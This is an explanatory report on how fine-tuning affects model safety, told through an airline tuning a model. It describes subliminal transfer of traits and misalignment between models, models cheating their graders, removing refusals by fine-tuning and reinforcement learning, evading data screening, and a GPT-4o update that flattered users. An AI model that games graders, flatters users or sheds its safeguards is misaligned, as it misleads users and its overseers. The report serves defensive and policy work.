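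Fixing the grader is a better remedy than any special prompt. It worked in the control runs, and the airline needs a sound grader anyway to get the jobs done properly.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A customer can clean its data, fix its grader and still pass on a fault if another model wrote the training data. Cloud and colleagues described this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure and repeated it:

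1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

When Nief and colleagues used a preference for wolves as the trait, the share of the student's answers that named wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. That preference is harmless, but Schreiber and Goldstein note that Cloud and colleagues also passed misalignment from teacher to student this way.

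*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same base. The reason is similar to why an adapter fits only one base. A prompt about wolves slightly shifts the numbers the teacher generates, through accidental connections in the teacher's weights. Only a student with the same connections can reproduce the shift by moving towards wolves.

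Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* by adding random noise to the model before copying it into teacher and student. If the numbers carried some hidden meaning, the noise should have weakened the transfer. But transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model, which supports the idea that the connections are accidental. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes instead that the student learns a fixed shift in its internal values.

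Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the adapter's rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction given before each conversation, differed between training and testing. With no system prompt at test time, the wolf figure was only 12.9%. They saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe got nearly 100% in a Llama 3.1 model with different settings.

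The claim in Nief and colleagues' title may also be too strong. Cloud and colleagues saw the clearest transfer in GPT models tuned through OpenAI's service. Nief and colleagues say OpenAI doesn't disclose its tuning method, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes it as training all the weights. If that is right, adapters can't fully explain the transfer.

Ordinary text can also pass traits from one model to another. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026) used a biased GPT-4.1 nano to paraphrase text, then strictly filtered out paraphrases that showed any sign of the trait. Two of five traits still passed strongly to the student, the model trained on the remaining text. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), traits that reached the first student in a chain of models faded only slowly in later ones.

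The airline would face this problem only if it trained a model on data from a faulty model with the same base. For example, its tuned model might have learned to cheat, and the airline might use that model to label new reports for training a fresh copy of the base. Someone reading the labels might find nothing wrong. To avoid this, the airline could use a teacher from another model family or have mechanics label the reports. Using the untouched original as the teacher, as Thinking Machines did to repair its tuned assistant, also carries little risk of this kind because it passes on habits the provider tested.

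### Why the tuned model needs its own tests

A provider's safety results apply to the base weights W₀, but the airline runs those weights plus an adapter, W₀ + (α/r)BA, which the provider has usually never tested. The airline has to test the two together, in the harness and with the prompts that its staff will use, even if it sends only repair reports through the adapter.

Inspecting the weights or internal values can't replace testing how the model behaves. Wang and colleagues could sometimes see the toxic persona feature rise before the model's answers got worse, which would make it a useful early warning. But Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that keeping the internal direction associated with refusals intact was not a reliable sign that the model still behaved safely.

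| What to retest | How the airline could do it | When it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Send the same harmful requests to the base and tuned models, and compare each category | After any tuning |
| Wrongful refusals | Ask maintenance questions that sound dangerous but aren't | After adding safety examples |
| Unrelated questions | Ask for opinions and everyday advice, first plainly and then in the format of a repair report | After training on answers of doubtful quality |
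| Cheating | Set tasks with a loophole the grader would miss, and read what the model does | After reinforcement fine-tuning |
| Inherited traits | Test a wide range of behaviour, not only the teacher's known faults | After training on a related model's outputs |

The third row uses the repair-report format because Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can pass the plain version of a test and fail a version that resembles its training. The last row needs to cover a wide range of traits because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

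It takes many test questions to find a rare fault reliably. If a model misbehaves in 0.41% of answers, a test with 100 answers will miss the fault about two times in three. The airline would need roughly 730 answers, all without the fault, to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.41%. A few hundred may be enough for a tool that only files reports. A model that can open and close maintenance jobs should be tested on more, especially in the format used in its daily work.

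The airline should compare every new version with the original base as well as with the version it replaces. If each quarter's training lowers the refusal rate by two points, no comparison between successive versions will look alarming, but after two years the rate will have fallen by 16 points.

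## How misuse of tuning and weights is limited, and who is responsible

An airline might weaken a model's refusals by accident when tuning it. Other customers might do so on purpose, or train a model to write malware or help with a biological weapon. A provider that hosts the tuning can intervene at several points. Once the weights leave its machines, it loses most of these opportunities and has to rely on contracts and any safeguards it built into the model before release.

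### Controls on a hosted service

The provider can start by verifying its customers, as OpenAI did when it limited reinforcement fine-tuning to verified organisations. This lets the provider identify and ban a customer that misuses the model, though it doesn't reveal what a customer intends. Identity checks are less effective against organised fraud, such as the 24,000 fake accounts in Anthropic's complaint about distillation.

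OpenAI automatically screens both the training file and the test file. The screening starts when the customer starts a job, not when it uploads the file, and large files take longer. Once a file has passed, the customer can use it again without delay. An airline whose archive mentions explosive cartridges and toxic fluids should allow time for a false alarm. Screening isn't enough by itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that reliably detecting disguised harmful training data is still an open problem.

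The provider can therefore also test the tuned model before letting the customer use it. In 2025, OpenAI tested each finished model in 13 categories of harm and blocked it if too many answers in any category failed. Microsoft ran similar checks on Azure. These tests catch a model that plainly no longer refuses harmful requests, but are less likely to catch one that misbehaves only when a prompt resembles its training data, as some of the models trained on insecure code did.

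After that, the provider can watch how customers use the model, because every request passes through its machines. In 2025, OpenAI kept API requests and answers for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse, though some customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. An airline whose reports include technicians' names might want that arrangement, but the provider would then have less evidence if one of the airline's staff misused the model.

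Finally, the provider can withdraw the tuned model, which works for faults as well as misuse. Casper and colleagues cite an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged self-harm, which OpenAI handled by returning to an earlier version.

Several imperfect controls can work well together. Suppose that screening, testing and monitoring each miss one harmful tuning job in five. If their mistakes were independent, only one harmful job in 125 would get past all three. They probably aren't independent, since someone who makes harmful data look harmless will also try to make the model look harmless. The share that gets through would then be between one in 125 and one in five, and no provider publishes enough for an outsider to estimate it more precisely.

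### What the provider loses with the weights

A company that can read a model's weights can run the model without the provider's filters, train it on anything and keep the results private. The table compares the two main ways of sharing weights with tuning on the provider's servers.

| Control | Tuning on the provider's servers | Licensed weights in a named cloud | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
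| Check the customer | Yes | Yes, before signing | No |
| Screen the training data | Yes | Only if the contract or software provides for it | No |
| Test the tuned model | Yes | Only if the contract or software provides for it | No |
| Filter requests and answers | Yes | Depends on who controls the software | The user can remove the filter |
| Monitor use | Yes | Depends on the licence and the cloud | No |
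| Withdraw the model | Yes | Yes, by ending the licence and stopping the machines | No |

A provider that licenses weights can make up for some of this by choosing its customers. Microsoft required customers to apply for the private preview of MAI-Thinking-1, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*. This approach works best with few customers, because a single leak is enough to defeat it. If each licensee had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 18% with 20 licensees and 63% with 100.

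Requiring customers to use a particular cloud, as Dobler reports Microsoft does with Azure for its licensed weights, lowers that risk and lets the provider stop the machines. The requirement doesn't by itself reveal what the model is being trained to do, because a customer renting 50 chips for a week looks much the same to the cloud operator whether the training data is repair reports or malware. Encrypted hardware can allow only an approved training program to run.

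Licence terms can forbid harmful uses of open weights, but they mostly restrain people who have a reputation and assets to lose. To enforce them, the provider also has to recognise its model in someone else's product. Casper and colleagues describe tests that can tell with little computation whether one model descends from another, but checking every model on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, would take millions of comparisons. Marks hidden in a model's output can disappear after ordinary changes to the model, such as fine-tuning it or merging it with another.

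For open weights, the most important safeguards are those built into the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of public models have been tuned specifically to remove refusals, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also accept that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this slow and expensive.

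### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may still be able to answer them if someone removes the refusals. That person gains much less if the relevant material was never in the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering the training data to remove biology text that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens.

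Their filter works in two stages:

1. A program looks for words from a list of terms common in such material. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in. About 92% of the documents for the main part of training passed at this point.
2. A small language model reads each remaining document and estimates how likely it is to contain the unwanted knowledge. Documents above a set threshold are left out.

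The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips and used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skips the second stage and removes every document the word list flags. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in the final part, including a good deal of harmless biology. Neither version noticeably hurt the models' performance on unrelated tests.

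It was hard to measure what a model didn't know, because it could beat chance on the standard multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but picking the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer without seeing the question, and added a harder test in which a model can't compare the options.

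They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text also didn't restore the removed knowledge, but it quickly undid the later protections. This second result matters more to a company like the airline, because it means harmless tuning shouldn't undo this safeguard as it can undo refusals.

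The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, that is about $100, so a serious attacker could afford a much larger one. Finding and preparing the right training text may be a bigger obstacle than the computing cost, but Casper and colleagues say it's unclear how big.

There is also an easier way round. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper into the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A model with a search tool could find such papers itself. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal handling of harmful topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences they tried survived fine-tuning and supplied text together. (Their counterargument is that if a search tool can easily find the information, a person could search for it without the model.)

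Filtering seems to work for whole areas of specialist knowledge, but it works badly for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, which a model can acquire without specialist texts. Computer security is harder still, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. The models were also small and deliberately undertrained by commercial standards, so the result may not carry over to a much larger model that learns more from each document the filter misses.

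### Training a model to resist retraining

Another approach is to make the finished weights hard to retrain. The best-known early attempt was by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Their method simulates many attacks. For each one, it fine-tunes the model on harmful data, measures how well the attack works, and changes the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. They reported safeguards that held for hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

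Later results were less favorable. According to O'Brien and colleagues, two other groups found that the method resisted fine-tuning attacks poorly, and that the protected models wrote less fluently and did worse on unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left the method out of their own comparison because it was expensive and unreliable.

Other such defences have a similar record. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but Casper and colleagues put the best result under outside testing at several hundred steps. Some of that gap comes from the different units, since 300 steps with 16 examples each use 4,800 examples. The rest is probably because developers tend to test a defence against attacks like those they trained it on, while outsiders can change the learning rate, the data or the method until something works.

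*TamperBench* (2026) is an attempt to make such claims comparable. It tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against the same nine kinds of attack. Until tests like this become routine, a customer or regulator shouldn't rely much on a provider's claim that its open weights are "tamper-resistant" unless someone else has tried to tamper with them.

### Testing the worst case before release

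A provider that can't stop people from retraining its model can at least find out beforehand how dangerous the retrained model would be. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this for OpenAI before the release of gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker with good engineers and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could train it much further.

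One round of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers to harmful requests was enough to bring the model's refusal rate close to zero, and it left the model's general ability intact. The researchers then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including lab protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles.

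In biology, the retrained model improved considerably, partly because it had stopped refusing. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3, a closed model of the time, on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in lab protocols.

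The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. On simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, neither the model nor o3 ever succeeded without hints. The model failed mostly because it managed its time poorly and used tools clumsily, which training on security puzzles doesn't fix.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained versions stayed below the company's "High" level of danger, and OpenAI published the weights. For biology, "High" means a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

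Wallace and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses. They didn't give the rival open-weight models the same training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. But their tools were simple and their data limited, so a patient attacker might get more out of the model than they did. OpenAI also had a conflict of interest, because it was testing a model it wanted to release.

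The tests also cast some doubt on mild filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of biology in several of the datasets used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose training data had no such reduction. This doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove the dangerous material completely, because a model trained on half as many biology papers can still learn most of the same material.

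A more basic problem is that OpenAI ran these tests once, in 2025, while the weights will be available permanently. Anyone can now retrain gpt-oss with the methods and tools of December 2026, and in 2028 with better ones. Comparing each release only with what is already public is also flawed, because each model can look acceptable if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, yet the total increase after ten releases may be large. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say that providers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

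Even so, OpenAI reported more than its competitors. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, and gpt-oss was the only one with reported tests of this kind. The documentation for six mentioned removing unsafe training data, mostly in a few sentences. None mentioned training to resist tampering or releasing the model in stages. A provider may do such work without publishing it, but then customers can't take it into account.

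### The case for releasing weights

Open weights let a company like the airline keep its data private and its model running, whatever the provider does.

Open weights also benefit independent researchers. Anyone can examine an open-weight model's internals and repeat experiments on it, and the provider can't change or retire the model halfway through. Much of what is known about how tuning affects safety comes from open-weight models. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model nearly as capable as the best of its time.

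Another argument is that if only a handful of companies hold the best models, those companies have the power to decide who may use them and for what.

However, a provider can't take back weights it has released. OpenAI was able to undo its bad GPT-4o update in days. If someone found an equally serious fault in gpt-oss-120b, which at one point had over three million downloads a month, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't make anyone use it or delete their old copies.

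How much this matters depends on what the model can do. The advantages clearly outweigh the risks for a model that can barely help a novice, which includes most models an airline would tune to file reports. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a mistake could kill many people, and better privacy for companies wouldn't make up for that. A gradual release makes sense for the difficult cases in between, where tests are noisy and nobody knows how much further the model could be trained. The provider can start with hosted access, then license the weights to selected customers, and publish them only if nothing alarming turns up. Waiting loses the provider some revenue and goodwill, but it can still publish later.

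### The EU's one-third rule

When a tuned model causes harm, several companies may have been involved. One trained the base model, another tuned it, and perhaps a third put it into a product. The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, so it matters whether a customer that tunes such a model becomes a provider.

A customer that modifies another company's model usually doesn't become the provider of the modified version. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), that happens only if the modification is significant. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a significant modification is one that uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

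MAI-Thinking-1 shows how far most customers are from that limit. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training software works out how to change it.

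LeMagIT's *Pour s’émanciper d’Anthropic et d’OpenAI, Microsoft lance la famille de modèles MAI* reports that the model uses 35.6 billion weights at a time and was trained on about 33,550 billion tokens. A customer might tune all the weights on a billion tokens, the equivalent of nearly a million of the airline's repair reports.

| | Tokens | Operations | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's training | 33.55 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
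| The EU's limit | 11.2 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 33.3% |
| The customer's training | 1 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.003% |

The customer could repeat its training 11,000 times and stay under the limit. The figures are approximate and may leave out some of Microsoft's reinforcement learning, but including it would make the customer's share even smaller.

Providers often keep their training figures secret. According to the law firm Freshfields, a customer who can't find or estimate the amount of computation used in the original training uses a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, and a third of 10²⁵ for one with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable and potentially harmful models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists these numbers as if they always applied, which would make the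 rule much stricter for large ordinary models. Under the lower limit, a customer could train a model of this size on about 156 billion tokens before becoming a provider, which is still far more than most companies have.

Cursor is one of the few companies that would clearly exceed the limit. If its own training of Composer 2 used three times as much computation as Moonshot had used on the base model, that was nine times the limit, and Cursor would count as the provider of Composer 2 in the EU.

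A customer that crosses the threshold has fewer duties than the original provider. It must document only its own changes and the data it added, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of that data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the customer must meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. MAI-Thinking-1 is below that level by this estimate, but would exceed it if Microsoft's reinforcement learning added 40% to the total.

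A company can't reliably avoid a provider's duties by keeping its tuned model in-house. The Commission also counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to the service it sells, and an airline has to maintain its aircraft to sell flights. The airline doesn't have a provider's duties because its training run is small.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. But the Commission will follow them when it enforces the rules, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

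Computation is a convenient measure because a company can calculate it in advance, but it is a poor measure of danger. In the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their own models, fine-tuning used 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. An attacker can remove a model's refusals with even less. So a company could make a model much more dangerous without becoming its provider under the guidelines. Criminal law would still apply to what the company did with the model, but the Act's duties to test and document general-purpose models would stay with the original provider, which may not know about the change.

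The Act requires a provider to give companies that build on its model, such as the airline, information about the model's intended uses, acceptable use policy and training data. Microsoft is the provider of MAI-Thinking-1, but its model card lists both the acceptable use policy and the public data summary as information the provider "has not supplied". The card refers to a technical paper for other details. A European customer should ask for the policy and the data summary before it tunes the model.

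Providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply this information unless the model has systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. An airline that tunes such a model may have to find out the rest for itself.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 14 times the estimate for MAI-Thinking-1. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an earlier model. An ordinary customer that tunes a model already above the limit almost certainly doesn't count as a frontier developer, because the law defines one by the computation that the company itself has used or intends to use. The strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million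 in annual revenue.

The Californian law has no separate rule for distilled models. Training a student model usually takes far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the law would normally not cover the student even if it covers the teacher.

New York's legislature tried to close that gap. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. That rule would not have covered the airline's filing tool but might have covered a large company's family of small models. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments may have removed the $5 million rule, so a company planning a distillation on that scale should check the amended definition.

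None of these rules determines who pays when a tuned model misclassifies a report of a hydraulic leak as a cabin lighting fault and nobody repairs the leak. Aviation law makes the airline responsible for keeping its aircraft airworthy, whichever software it uses. If its contract allows, the airline might recover some of its losses from a provider that hosted the model. It would have no such claim if it used an open-weight model under the MIT or Apache licence.
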